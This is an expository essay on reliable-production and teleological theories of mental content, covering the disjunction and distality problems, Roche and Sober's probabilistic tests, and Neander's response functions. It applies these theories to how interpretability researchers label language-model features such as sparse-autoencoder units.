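# Reliable-production theories of representational content and the labelling of neural network features

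## What it is for a state to represent something, and what a network feature is

Philosophers of mind have long asked how a physical state, such as the firing of a nerve cell, can be about something outside itself. Some answers appeal to the state's causes. On a reliable-production theory, a perceptual state represents whatever reliably produces it, or whatever it has the function of being reliably produced by. The modern versions date from the late 1970s and were meant to apply to people and animals. Researchers now assign contents to parts of artificial neural networks in much the same way, by looking for the inputs that activate each part.

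The two practices are closely related, as examples from a toad and a language model show. When a worm crawls past a toad, T5.2 cells in the toad's midbrain fire strongly, and the toad turns and snaps. Wang and Arbib (1991) concluded that the firing of such a cell "signals the presence of a worm-like stimulus". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported a unit in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. They named it after the bridge, and their first evidence for the name was a handful of the passages that activate it most.

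In both cases, someone looked at what activates the state and named its content accordingly, but the state also responds to other things. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert says that the T5.2 cells respond "preferably but not exclusively" to wormlike moving objects, though he grants that one might be tempted to call them "worm detectors". Templeton and colleagues report that the bridge unit is weakly active on other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. This raises the question of what the cell or the unit really represents, and what would make one answer right and the others wrong.

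### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as the firing of a cell. The content is what the vehicle stands for, perhaps a worm. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Knowing everything about the vehicle is not enough to know the content. An experimenter can know which cell fires, how fast and through which connections, and still not know whether the content is *worm*, *prey* or *long thing moving lengthwise*.

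The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares the content of an experience to the contents of a newspaper story, meaning the information that the story conveys. This is a better comparison than water in a bucket, which suggests that content is something inside the state. On this conception, you specify an experience's content by stating the conditions under which the experience is accurate. If you see a red fish in a mirror without noticing the mirror, your experience is inaccurate, because it looks as if there is a fish in front of you when there is none.

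Some philosophers deny that experiences are accurate or inaccurate. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, held that the sensory part of an experience is a raw feel and that only the accompanying judgment can be wrong. A neighbour's car in the driveway may mislead you into thinking that she is home, yet the car is not inaccurate about anything. Similarly, a state of a cell or network can mislead an animal or a machine without being a representation. Most of the theories at issue assume that perceptual states do have contents and try to explain which contents they have.

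A state misrepresents when it occurs although what it represents is absent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and mistake it for a cat. The content of your state is *cat*, although no cat is there.

Natural signs cannot go wrong in this way. Smoke in a forest means fire and certain spots mean measles, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* puts the point, if smoke naturally means fire then there really must be a fire. The sentence "Colleen has measles" is different, since it keeps its meaning when Colleen is healthy. Fred Dretske, one of the founders of the causal approach, made the first relation precise under the name of indication. A state of type R indicates a condition C if and only if, given certain background conditions,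 the probability of C given R is one:

P(C | R) = 1

Nothing that meets this standard can be mistaken. A theory that builds representation out of causes and correlations therefore starts from a relation that does not allow error, and it needs something else to explain how error is possible.

Machine learning researchers use the word "representation" more loosely. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a representation in the engineer's sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. Engineers can work with such encodings without asking what fixes their content. Landau and Keren accept this usage, but they object when researchers slide from it to claims about what a model represents in the stronger sense, in which a representation can be wrong.

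### The crude causal theory and its two problems

The simplest causal theory of content is the one Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory. In its barest form, it holds that states of type R represent Cs if and only if Cs cause Rs. Fodor's own wording, which Robert Cummins examines in *Covariance II*, adds reliability. A type of symbol expresses the property "whose instantiations reliably cause their tokenings", which means that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. On this view, if dogs reliably cause a certain pattern of firing in your brain, that pattern represents dogs.

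The theory has real attractions. It explains meaning without using any notion of meaning along the way, and it gives experimenters something to do, which is to vary the input and record the response. It is also, near enough, what a scientist takes for granted in naming a cell or a unit after its trigger. But it runs into trouble as soon as one draws the chain of causes that leads to a perceptual state:

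dog → light reflected from the dog → pattern on the retina → signals in the visual system → state

The dog and the pattern it produces on the retina both help to cause the state. The dog is a distal cause, meaning one far from the state in the causal chain, and the retinal pattern is a proximal cause, meaning one close to it. An intermediate content names a link between the object and the state, such as *dog-shaped pattern on the retina*. The distality problem is to explain why the state represents the distal object rather than an intermediate link.

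Hardly anyone doubts that perception represents external objects. When you see a chair across the room, you can walk over and sit on the chair itself, not on a pattern of firing in your retinas. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that perceptual states represent external objects, "not light waves or retinal images", and sees this fact as a fundamental problem for any theory that fixes content from the input side. Requiring the cause to produce the state reliably makes the problem worse, if anything. A dog produces the visual state only by way of a retinal pattern, and a good photograph in the dog's place would produce the same pattern and so the same state. If reliability alone fixes content, the state will therefore tend to represent the retinal pattern rather than the dog.

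A fox seen far off at dusk might set off the state that dogs normally set off. You seem to have mistaken the fox for a dog, but the crude causal theory cannot count this as an error. Because foxes also cause the state, the theory includes them in what the state represents. The content becomes the disjunction *dog or fox*, which is true of the fox. Any would-be error becomes a correct representation in the same way. Fodor calls this the disjunction problem, the problem of explaining why a state set off by both A and B represents A, and is mistaken about B, rather than representing "A or B".

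A defender might reply that foxes do not cause the state *reliably*, but Cummins has two answers. First, if we describe the circumstances in enough detail, down to the angle and the light, the fox will be a reliable cause in circumstances like those. Second, some errors are systematic. A person who regularly mistakes shrews for mice has a state that shrews reliably cause. The second answer seems stronger, since the first lets the critic pick whatever description makes the cause reliable.

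A thought can also be caused by something outside its content without being an error. For example, the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may make you think of a dog. You have made no mistake, even though your thought is not about the question. A theory can set such cases aside if it starts with perception and derives the contents of abstract thought from there.

Some writers treat the two problems as one under Fodor's label. It is useful to separate them, because an easy answer to one can make the other look solved when it is not. If the state represents the retinal pattern, for example, the fox at dusk no longer produces an error, since a doglike pattern really is on the retina, but only because the state no longer represents dogs. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that newer theories of this type, which focus on cognitive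 science, still do not fully solve the problem of error and still assign contents at the wrong distance.

### What a network feature is

A language model is a long calculation. Text goes in as numbers, the network transforms them in a series of layers, and the last layer yields a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way from input to output. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and on any given input its activation is one number. (The likeness to a nerve cell is loose.)

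Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means that several seemingly unrelated kinds of input activate them. Early work on image networks had suggested that single neurons might each carry one content, such as *red* or *vertical edge*. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the usual explanation of polysemanticity: the model encodes more things than it has neurons for, so it has to spread each of them over many neurons.

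The activations of a whole layer can be treated as one list of numbers. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons, and one can measure how strongly the layer is active along it. With just two neurons, let the direction be (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are 3 and 4, the activity along the direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If they are 4 and −3, it is zero, even though neither neuron's activation is zero. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions. This causes some interference, since activity along one direction shows up faintly along others.

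Nobody can read such directions off the model by inspection. To find them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few units drawn from a large set. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the first step takes the list of activations *x* and computes an activity for each unit *i*:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + c_i)

Here *w_i* and *c_i* are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second step rebuilds the activations by adding up the units' directions *d_i*, each in proportion to its unit's activity, plus a constant *b*:

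x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training makes the following sum as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in proportion to λ, and so pushes most units to zero on most inputs. Nothing in the formula refers to bridges or to meaning of any kind, and people assign contents to the units after training.

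The largest autoencoder in that work had about 34 million units, including the bridge unit. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or part of a word). The reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations, so the units may not have captured a good part of what went on in that layer. Roughly 65 percent of the units were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders often yield meaningful units, but that their efficacy is still debated.

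Researchers use the word "features" both for these units and for what the units respond to. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace the confusion to a failure to separate vehicle from content. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples, some of them from a single paper by Chris Olah and colleagues. That paper describes layers that contain "features like edge or curve detectors", which are parts of the network, and neurons that recognise "dog related features", which belong to the dog.

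From here on, "feature" means the vehicle, which is a unit of a network's activity (a neuron, a direction or a sparse-autoencoder unit) that researchers treat as carrying one content. "Property" means what the feature responds to in the input. A feature's top-activating inputs are the inputs in a dataset on which its activation is highest, and researchers usually start with these when they label the feature.

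Both of the philosophers' problems also apply to network features. The causal chain from the Golden Gate Bridge to the feature passes through a writer, a sentence and a string of tokens, so the feature may represent the bridge or only a way of writing about it. Other monuments activate the feature weakly, which may be an error or a sign that they are part of its content.

The answers matter because people often read a label as a statement of what a model perceives, believes or feels. In *Golden Gate Claude*, its public announcement of the bridge result, Anthropic said it had found millions of concepts in the "mind" of its model, with "mind" in quotation marks. The answers matter more when the labels are emotion words. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters in 171 emotional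 states, then extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on the stories. The direction labelled "desperate" is active when a user writes about an eviction notice and lost savings. The researchers found that such directions influence what the model does, but stressed that this does not imply any subjective experience of emotion. Anthropic has since used emotion probes of this kind in the welfare section of the system card (its published report on testing) for Claude Mythos Preview.

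Labels such as "lying" or "deception" bear more directly on safety, since researchers hope to catch a dishonest model by looking inside it. Templeton and colleagues found features related to both, but warned against inferring much from their existence, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature that is most active on passages about liars could be evidence only that the model knows about lies.

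## The view that a state represents its most reliable cause

The crude causal theory goes wrong because it counts every reliable cause of a state as part of what the state represents. An obvious repair is to count only the most reliable cause. If dogs nearly always set off a state and distant foxes only occasionally do, then on this view the state represents dogs, and it is in error when a fox sets it off. Unlike Dretske's definition of indication, the theory doesn't require a dog to be present every time the state occurs, so it allows for such errors.

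The view is attractive because you can work out what a state represents from just its possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with the state. You do not need to know how the state evolved or how the animal learned to produce it, or to decide what the state is for. Usher argues in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* that a theory can explain misrepresentation without appealing to biological functions, which he thinks bring difficulties of their own.

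Experimenters can also measure the probabilities. Dretske's condition was of little use to them because it required a probability of one, which no measured response ever reaches (Eliasmith 2005, *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*). It is more practical to record a cell's responses under many conditions and compare probabilities to see which feature of the environment the responses depend on most. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, counts it as a merit that we then discover what a cell represents instead of trusting our intuitions, and he expects some surprises.

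Artiga and Sebastián, who criticise theories of this type, grant that they might capture how neuroscientists actually reason. Many researchers follow a method that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel pioneered in 1959, and take a cell in early vision to represent the stimulus most likely to make it respond strongly.

Eliasmith also argues directly that to represent something is to stand in for it, and that a cell stands in best for whatever its responses depend on most. One difficulty is that a cell deep in the visual system may stand in better for the pattern on the retina than for the dog.

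### Rupert's best test theory

Robert Rupert proposed a simple version in 1999. His theory covers only terms for natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in nature whatever we choose to call them, such as species and chemical substances. The terms belong to a "language of thought", an inner code in which, on this hypothesis, thinking takes place. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory, a simple term of this sort refers to the members of a natural kind K if and only if members of K are more efficient in causing it, in that subject, than the members of any other natural kind. (A further clause sets aside terms whose reference the subject has deliberately fixed.)

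Efficiency here is a frequency, namely the share of encounters with a kind in which the term occurs. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an imaginary log of one creature's encounters. If the three kinds in the log are foxes, dogs and cats, the entries for one symbol come to this:

| Kind | Encounters | Times the symbol occurred | Probability of the symbol given the kind | Probability of the kind given the symbol |
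|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Dogs | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.375 |
| Cats | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The symbol means *dog* under Rupert's rule because dogs set it off on every encounter. Foxes set it off more often in total, but only because the creature met twice as many foxes as dogs. The log serves only as a sample for estimating how often each animal sets off the symbol when encountered, and the reason the creature has the symbol does not affect its meaning under the rule.

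Rupert suggested that he needed the restriction to natural kinds to block disjunctive contents. *Dog or fox-on-a-dark-night-at-a-distance* is not a natural kind, so the symbol cannot mean that. But he may not need the restriction for this, according to an argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*. In the log, dogs and foxes together set off the symbol on seven of nine encounters, a rate of 0.78, which is lower than the rate for dogs alone. The rate for any mixed group is an average of the rates for its members, so it can never exceed the highest of them.

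The theory also excludes some other unwanted causes. A microelectrode in the right place might produce the symbol every time, but most creatures never encounter one, and only actual encounters count. A drug such as LSD may well be a natural kind, but it presumably causes many different symbols on different occasions, and none of them often. Questions are harder to exclude. For a small child who has encountered few pigs, "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" could be a more efficient cause of the pig symbol than pigs are, and the theory would then imply that the symbol means the question.

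The restriction to natural kinds matters more for the distality problem. Dogs cause the symbol only by way of patterns on the retina and signals in the brain, so a dog can hardly be more efficient at causing it than those patterns are. Rupert can reply that a doglike retinal pattern is not a natural kind, so it is not a candidate. Artiga and Sebastián answer with a dilemma. If photons or types of neural activity count as natural kinds, the problem returns in full. Rupert is probably committed to counting them, since he accepts as natural any kind that is useful in a successful science that does not itself deal in mental contents. If they do not count, the theory rules out by definition things that people do sometimes represent. A defender could soften the second point by limiting the theory to perception, but the theory would still be using the restriction to exclude causes that the statistics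 were supposed to exclude.

### Two meanings of "most reliable"

The last two columns of the log show two things that "the most reliable cause" could mean. It could be the kind of animal most likely to set off the symbol, which is dogs, or the kind most likely to be present when the symbol occurs, which is foxes.

Let B stand for the occurrence of the state and X for the presence of a possible cause. Pr(B | X) is the probability that the state occurs given that the cause is present. Artiga and Sebastián call this a forward probability, and they call Pr(X | B), the probability that the cause is present given that the state occurs, a backward probability. Bayes' theorem connects them:

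Pr(X | B) = Pr(B | X) × Pr(X) / Pr(B)

Since Pr(B) is the same for every candidate, the two rankings can differ only because some causes are more common than others. A rare cause that never fails to produce the state wins on the forward reading, and a common cause that produces it fairly often may win on the backward one. (The labels of network features raise the same question, because the inputs that activate a feature most need not be the inputs usually present when it is active.)

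Eliasmith thinks that neuroscientists and philosophers have paid too much attention to the forward probability. An experimenter who shows an animal a known stimulus and records the response is taking what he calls the observer's perspective. The animal has the opposite task, because it must work out what is probably in its environment from the activity of its own cells. Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey a face turned 45 degrees from a cell's preferred angle. Because of the lighting, the cell might fire at a rate that more often goes with a face at 50 degrees. The observer, who knows what is on the screen, would record the content as 45 degrees, but from the animal's perspective the content is 50 degrees and the representation is slightly wrong.

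A blowfly experiment shows how much the choice can matter. Robert de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek tethered a fly and made long recordings from H1, a neuron about four synapses from the light receptors that is sensitive to the velocity of things in view. From the recordings they estimated how often each velocity occurred together with each firing rate. In these data, the average firing rate for a given velocity follows a strongly curved, S-shaped line, while the best estimate of velocity for a given firing rate follows a nearly straight one. Eliasmith takes the straighter line as a point in favour of the animal's perspective. It shows that this perspective gives a simpler description, but the simpler description need not be the one that fixes content.

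His own theory, the statistical dependence hypothesis, holds that the causes relevant to a neuron's content are the set with "the highest statistical dependence with the neural responses under all stimulus conditions". Including all conditions allows for misrepresentation. If someone flashes a row of lights in quick succession, H1 responds as it would to movement. The flashes cause this response, but across all conditions H1's firing depends most on velocity, so it still represents a velocity, incorrectly.

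In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, Usher (2001) reached a similar view independently of the fly data. He holds that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, even if something outside that class caused it on a given occasion. Artiga and Sebastián state his theory as two conditions. A state R represents S only if S makes R more probable than any other candidate cause does, and R makes S more probable than any of the creature's other states does. Wolves and fat cats may sometimes trigger a state we can call DOG, but dogs trigger it more reliably, so DOG meets the first condition for representing dogs. A state that responds to mammals in general fails the second, because DOG is better evidence of a dog.

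Usher and Eliasmith both measure dependence by mutual information, which for a single state B and a single cause X is the logarithm of Pr(B | X) / Pr(B). Pr(B) is the same for every candidate cause, and taking the logarithm preserves their order. So whatever Eliasmith says about the animal's perspective, this measure ranks possible causes exactly as the forward probability Pr(B | X) does. Usher's second condition uses a backward probability, but to compare states rather than causes.

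Artiga and Sebastián argue that neither probability determines what a state represents. Predators avoid the dronefly, a harmless insect, because it looks like a honeybee. Intuitively, the predator's state represents bees and is mistaken about droneflies. Now suppose that bees and droneflies each set off the state 60 percent of the time. The forward reading gives a tie. If 60 percent of the insects are droneflies and 40 percent are bees, the backward reading favours droneflies, and it implies that you could change what the predator represents "by simply killing some bees". As mimics spread, bees might also evolve to look less like the shared pattern. Droneflies would then set off the state more dependably than bees do, and the forward reading would favour droneflies too.

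Rupert seems willing to accept such results. He considers females that respond more to males of another species than to males of their own, and suggests that the state may represent those other males. But if the predator's state represents a harmless fly, it is hard to explain why the predator refuses to eat it.

Another objection is that these theories let a state represent only one kind of cause. Some surfaces reflect different mixtures of light but look the same colour to us because they have the same effect on the eye's three types of cone cell. It seems natural to say that the resulting state represents either surface colour. But on these theories, if one of them causes the state slightly more reliably, the state represents only that one. Rupert allows disjunctive content when several kinds have roughly equal success rates, well above the rest. Artiga and Sebastián reply that a predator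 that regularly confuses bees and droneflies would also meet this condition, so its state would count as ambiguous when the predator is actually wrong half the time.

### Eight theories and 240 hybrids

These objections rely on intuitions about cases, and a defender can hope that a better formula would avoid them. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined a large family of formulas, those that use only a list of possible causes and the probabilities that relate them to the state. They asked whether each formula could solve the disjunction problem, the distality problem, and both together, which they call the hard problem.

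A theory passes a test if it gives the right answer on even one assignment of probabilities, however unrealistic. In the disjunction test, X and Y never occur together, each sometimes accompanies the state, and the right answer is that the state represents X, rather than Y or "X or Y". In the distality test, a remote cause produces X, X produces a proximal cause, and the proximal cause produces the state. Each cause raises the probability of everything after it, and the right answer is again X. A theory may use different probabilities in the two tests.

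| Theory | The state B represents X if and only if | Disjunction | Distality |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Pr(X given B) = 1 | fails | fails |
| T2 | Pr(B given X) = 1 | passes | fails |
| T3 | Pr(X given B) is greater than Pr(X) | passes | fails |
| T4 | Pr(B given X) is greater than Pr(B) | passes | fails |
| T5 | Pr(X given B) is higher than for any rival | fails | passes |
| T6 | Pr(B given X) is higher than for any rival | passes | fails |
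| T7 | Pr(X given B) − Pr(X) is higher than for any rival | passes | fails |
| T8 | Pr(B given X) − Pr(B) is higher than for any rival | passes | fails |

T3 and T4 are equivalent, because if X raises the probability of B, then B raises the probability of X. That leaves seven theories. There are 120 ways to join two or more of them with "and", and another 120 with "or". None of these 240 hybrids passes both tests.

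The totals are somewhat inflated. Roche and Sober count T8 as distinct from T6, but T8 subtracts the same number, Pr(B), from every candidate's score, so the two always produce the same winner. Fewer than half of the hybrids really differ from one another. Every hybrid still fails, so the duplication does not weaken the result.

One set of their figures shows how the two readings come apart over disjunctions. The forward probabilities are:

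Pr(B | X) = 1, Pr(B | X or Y) = 0.330, Pr(B | Y) = 0.149

On the forward reading X wins easily. Adding Y to X brings in many occasions on which the state does not occur, and this drags the average down. The backward probabilities for the same case are:

Pr(X or Y | B) = 0.608, Pr(X | B) = 0.392, Pr(Y | B) = 0.216

T5 always ranks "X or Y" above X, whatever the exact probabilities. "X or Y" is present whenever X is, and the state sometimes occurs when Y is present without X. T1 fails for a related reason, since those occurrences make Pr(X | B) less than one.

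### Why the forward reading favours the nearer cause

The forward reading fails the distality test just as inevitably. The proof depends on a relation called screening off. Let C be the retinal pattern that a dog produces. The pattern screens off the dog from the state if, once you know whether the pattern is there, learning that there is a dog tells you nothing more about whether the state will occur. In symbols:

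Pr(B | C and X) = Pr(B | C)

Pr(B | not-C and X) = Pr(B | not-C)

This is what one would expect if the dog affects the state only by way of the pattern.

When a dog is present, it either produces the pattern or fails to, perhaps because it is behind you. The probability of the state given the dog is therefore an average over these two possibilities:

Pr(B | X) = Pr(B | C and X) × Pr(C | X) + Pr(B | not-C and X) × Pr(not-C | X)

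Because the pattern screens off the dog, X drops out of the two terms that concern B:

Pr(B | X) = Pr(B | C) × Pr(C | X) + Pr(B | not-C) × Pr(not-C | X)

So Pr(B | X) lies between Pr(B | C) and Pr(B | not-C). The pattern makes the state more likely, so Pr(B | C) is the larger of the two. And since a dog sometimes fails to produce the pattern, the smaller figure has some weight in the average. It follows that Pr(B | X) is less than Pr(B | C). The gap is:

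Pr(B | C) − Pr(B | X) = Pr(not-C | X) × [Pr(B | C) − Pr(B | not-C)]

In Roche and Sober's example, the object, a dog, produces the pattern with probability 0.598. The state has a probability of 0.993 when the pattern is present and 0.103 when it is absent. Averaging these two figures, weighted by how likely the dog is to produce the pattern, gives the state a probability of 0.636 when the dog is present, compared with 0.993 when the pattern, its proximal cause, is present. Better eyesight would narrow this gap, but the two probabilities would be equal at best, and only if dogs always produced the pattern.

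With the same figures, the backward reading gives the right answer. Given that the state has occurred, the object has a probability of 0.676, the remote cause 0.637 and the proximal cause 0.632. But this result depends on the pattern never occurring without the object in the example. In general, the object is more probable than the pattern given the state only if the state occurs more often with the object and no pattern than with the pattern and no object. Foxes at dusk and good photographs can produce the pattern without a dog, and it is hard to think of many everyday cases in which the state occurs with a dog but no pattern. Roche and Sober warn that passing their test does not show that realistic probabilities would also pass it.

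A referee suggested that dogs produce different retinal patterns on different occasions, so a dog is more probable, given the state, than any single pattern. T5 captures this idea. But the probability of a dog may still be no higher than the probability that one of the patterns is present, and T5 fails the disjunction test in any case.

T7 is a compromise that starts from the backward probability and corrects for how common each cause is, but it favours the pattern over the object in the distality example. The state raises the probability of the pattern from 0.151 to 0.632, a gain of 0.481, and that of the object from 0.252 to 0.676, a gain of 0.424. The gain is smaller for the object because the state is evidence for the object only by being evidence for the pattern, and the two don't always occur together.

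Hybrids of these theories also fail. Under a theory that joins conditions with "and", a state represents X only if X meets all of them, so including T2, T6, T7 or T8 rules out the object in the chain, and including T5 rules out X in favour of the disjunction. The one remaining combination, T1 with T3/T4, fails the disjunction test because T1 does. A theory that joins conditions with "or" lets in too much. For example, including T6, T7 or T8 always admits the proximal cause.

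Roche and Sober also tried the standard statistical measure of correlation and a version of mutual information averaged over all possible outcomes. Both fail the distality test. Averaged mutual information fails because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. If a signal reaches you only through an intermediate stage, what you receive cannot carry more information about the source than about that stage.

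### Faces, photons and a reply from simplicity

Artiga and Sebastián had already raised the distality problem with an example from neuroscience. Researchers usually take the fusiform face area, a region of the brain, to represent faces. Suppose that a network there fires strongly when a face is present, and that when it fires, a face is the most likely thing to be present. Signals from the eye reach this network through the thalamus, where other groups of neurons are also active whenever a face is in view. The network will normally depend even more closely on these neurons than on faces, so a statistical theory implies that it represents activity in the thalamus rather than faces. Even if one could exclude brain states, *face-looking thing* would remain a rival to *face*. Artiga and Sebastián assert without argument that the dependence on the thalamus is stronger. Roche and Sober's proof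 justifies this claim, at least for theories that rank causes by the forward probability and for chains in which the nearer link screens off the face.

Eliasmith saw this difficulty and added a requirement that the thing represented must not fall under the computational description of the system, which would exclude neurons in the thalamus. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computation in terms of representation, so the requirement may be circular. They add that it excludes too much, because some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body. They also think it excludes too little, because photons are outside the system and so are not ruled out.

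Eliasmith argues separately that the state represents the dog rather than photons. The state does not depend on any particular photon, since each one is absorbed almost at once while the cells go on firing. It may depend on the whole set of photons that have ever bounced off the dog and were about to reach the eye, but Eliasmith thinks we should prefer the dog as the simpler choice. He adds that dogs also make noises and have a smell, so no set of photons could account for everything the state depends on. The state also leads to further judgments, such as *is vicious*, that he says make sense only when applied to dogs.

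These are reasonable grounds for preferring the dog, but they are not facts about which cause has the highest probability. The appeal to simplicity concerns our choice of description, and the appeal to viciousness concerns how the system uses the state. Eliasmith accepts this, since use helps to determine content in his full theory. That theory is therefore not purely statistical, and the theorem does not refute it, but the theorem does show that the theory needs its non-statistical additions to explain why the state represents the dog rather than the retina.

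### The formula that passes

One formula does pass both tests. Roche and Sober call it T11. Like T7, it compares the probability of X before and after the state occurs, but it squares both figures first, so that the state represents whichever X has the highest value of:

Pr(X | B)² − Pr(X)²

In the disjunction example, X scores 0.123, "X or Y" scores −0.309 and Y scores −0.374. In the distality example, the object scores 0.393, the proximal cause 0.377 and the remote cause 0.277. Squaring gives extra weight to causes that are already probable, which in the second example is just enough to put the object ahead of the rarer proximal cause.

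Roche and Sober do not endorse T11. They see no reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them or raise them to the fourth power. They also show that T11 fails a slightly harder disjunction test, in which X and Y each make the state more likely. If dogs and foxes both raise the probability of the state, the state raises the probability of both. The disjunction's score is then the sum of the two separate scores plus a further positive amount, so it is always higher than either.

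This harder test seems fairer because it describes the ordinary case. In the original example, the state has a probability of about 0.45 overall but only 0.149 when Y is present, so Y makes the state *less* likely. A fox that sets off the dog state does not make that state less likely. T7 also fails the harder test, for much the same reason as T11, while T6 still passes because its averages work as before. T6 is therefore the best solution to the disjunction problem, but it always favours the proximal cause.

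Roche and Sober still think the search should go on. They have ruled out many formulas but not all of them, and T11 proves that it is possible to pass both tests. Most of their tools come from Bayesian probability theory, and other formal frameworks may do better. They compare the programme to adaptationism in biology, the attempt to explain the traits of organisms by natural selection, which no one should abandon just because it has not yet solved a particular problem. The comparison seems generous, because adaptationism has many successes to set against its failures, while no statistical theory of content has yet passed a modest version of both tests with a formula that anyone would defend.

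*Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, by Sober, Shapiro and Roche, examines a theory on which a belief has a certain content if and only if the two are positively correlated. The theory allows error, since a positive correlation need not be perfect. The paper also identifies circumstances in which natural selection would lead organisms to form a belief with the content X rather than "X or Y". This helps with disjunctions, but the theory's condition is the one in T3 and T4, and every link in a causal chain from dog to belief can meet it.

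Artiga and Sebastián would appeal to function rather than statistics. A state might depend most strongly on something nearby and still have the function of representing something more distant. They note that this would be an awkward way to save the statistical view. If states usually represent distant things but depend most strongly on nearby ones, it is no longer obvious what the dependence contributes.

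## The view that a state represents what it has the function of being produced by

A smoke alarm outside a bathroom may go off more often for steam than for smoke, but its function is still to detect smoke. On theories that appeal to function, what a perceptual state represents similarly depends on what the system that produces it is supposed to respond to, even if something else sets the state off more often. An alarm's function comes from its manufacturer's intentions, but nobody designed a toad's visual system, so these theories need an account of function that doesn't rely on intentions.

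### From good conditions to functions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennis Stampe was one of the first philosophers in modern times to explain content by reliable causes. In his 1977 theory, a state represents what would cause it under "fidelity conditions", roughly those in which the system that produces the state works well. A fuel gauge with corroded wiring may read half full when the tank is empty. The reading still represents a half-full tank, because a half-full tank would produce it if the gauge were working well.

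The theory then depends on which conditions count as good. A natural answer is that they are the conditions in which the system performs its function. Defining them as the conditions in which the state is accurate would be circular, since accuracy is part of what the theory has to explain.

Fred Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Indication, as he defined it, leaves no room for error, but a state can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating. His example was a marine bacterium whose internal magnets, called magnetosomes, guide it down towards oxygen-poor sediment, away from the oxygen that would kill it. An experimenter can use a bar magnet to lead the bacteria upwards, where the oxygen kills them. This is misrepresentation only if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment. If their function is to indicate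 the local magnetic field, they indicated it correctly. Dretske concluded that he had not yet found a clear case of error.

### Functions as selected effects

Most theories of this type take functions to be selected effects. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the example of salivary glands, whose main function is to secrete saliva because that effect explains why natural selection kept them. The philosopher Karen Neander gave a more exact definition for physiology in 1991. On her definition, an item's function is to do whatever items of its type did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and caused the genes behind the item to be selected.

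This account separates functions from side effects. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so selection of hearts that pumped was also selection of hearts that thumped, but there was selection *for* pumping only. Collier (2018) explains in *Seeing Past Causes* that silent hearts would have served our ancestors just as well, while hearts that did not pump would have been useless.

The account also allows for malfunction. A damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function depends on what earlier glands did. If a gland's function were just what it does now, a gland that stopped secreting melatonin would no longer have that function, so its failure to secrete it would not be a malfunction. "Normal" and "supposed to" are descriptive terms here and don't imply anything about what ought to happen.

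A system can fail to perform its function, so if its function is to produce a state in response to a certain thing, a state produced by something else can count as an error. This can happen even when the system is undamaged. Healthy lungs fail to supply oxygen under water, and a healthy visual system can produce the wrong state in unusual light. Some philosophers extend the account to learning, which raises the question of whether training can give functions to parts of a neural network.

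### Neander's theory

This account is hard to combine with a causal theory of content. Functions are selected effects, but being caused by a worm is not an effect of a state in the toad's brain, so it is unclear how selection could favour the state for being caused by a worm.

In her 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander answers that some functions, which she calls response functions, are functions of responding to one thing by doing another. Martinez, in his review, cites her example of melatonin, a hormone that makes animals sleepy. Many animals do better producing melatonin when the light dims than when it brightens, or at random. Selection can therefore favour a gland for producing the hormone in response to dimming, and not just for producing it. It can likewise favour a visual system for going into a certain state in response to red things.

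Neander uses this notion to state what fixes the content of a sensory or perceptual representation:

*A state of type R in a sensory-perceptual system has the content "there's C" if and only if the system has the function of producing R-type states in response to C-type events, in virtue of their being C.*

The last phrase matters because any event has many properties, and only some of them affect what happens next. A brown millipede may set off a toad's T5.2 cells, but the cells would also have fired if it had been black, so they do not respond to it in virtue of its being brown.

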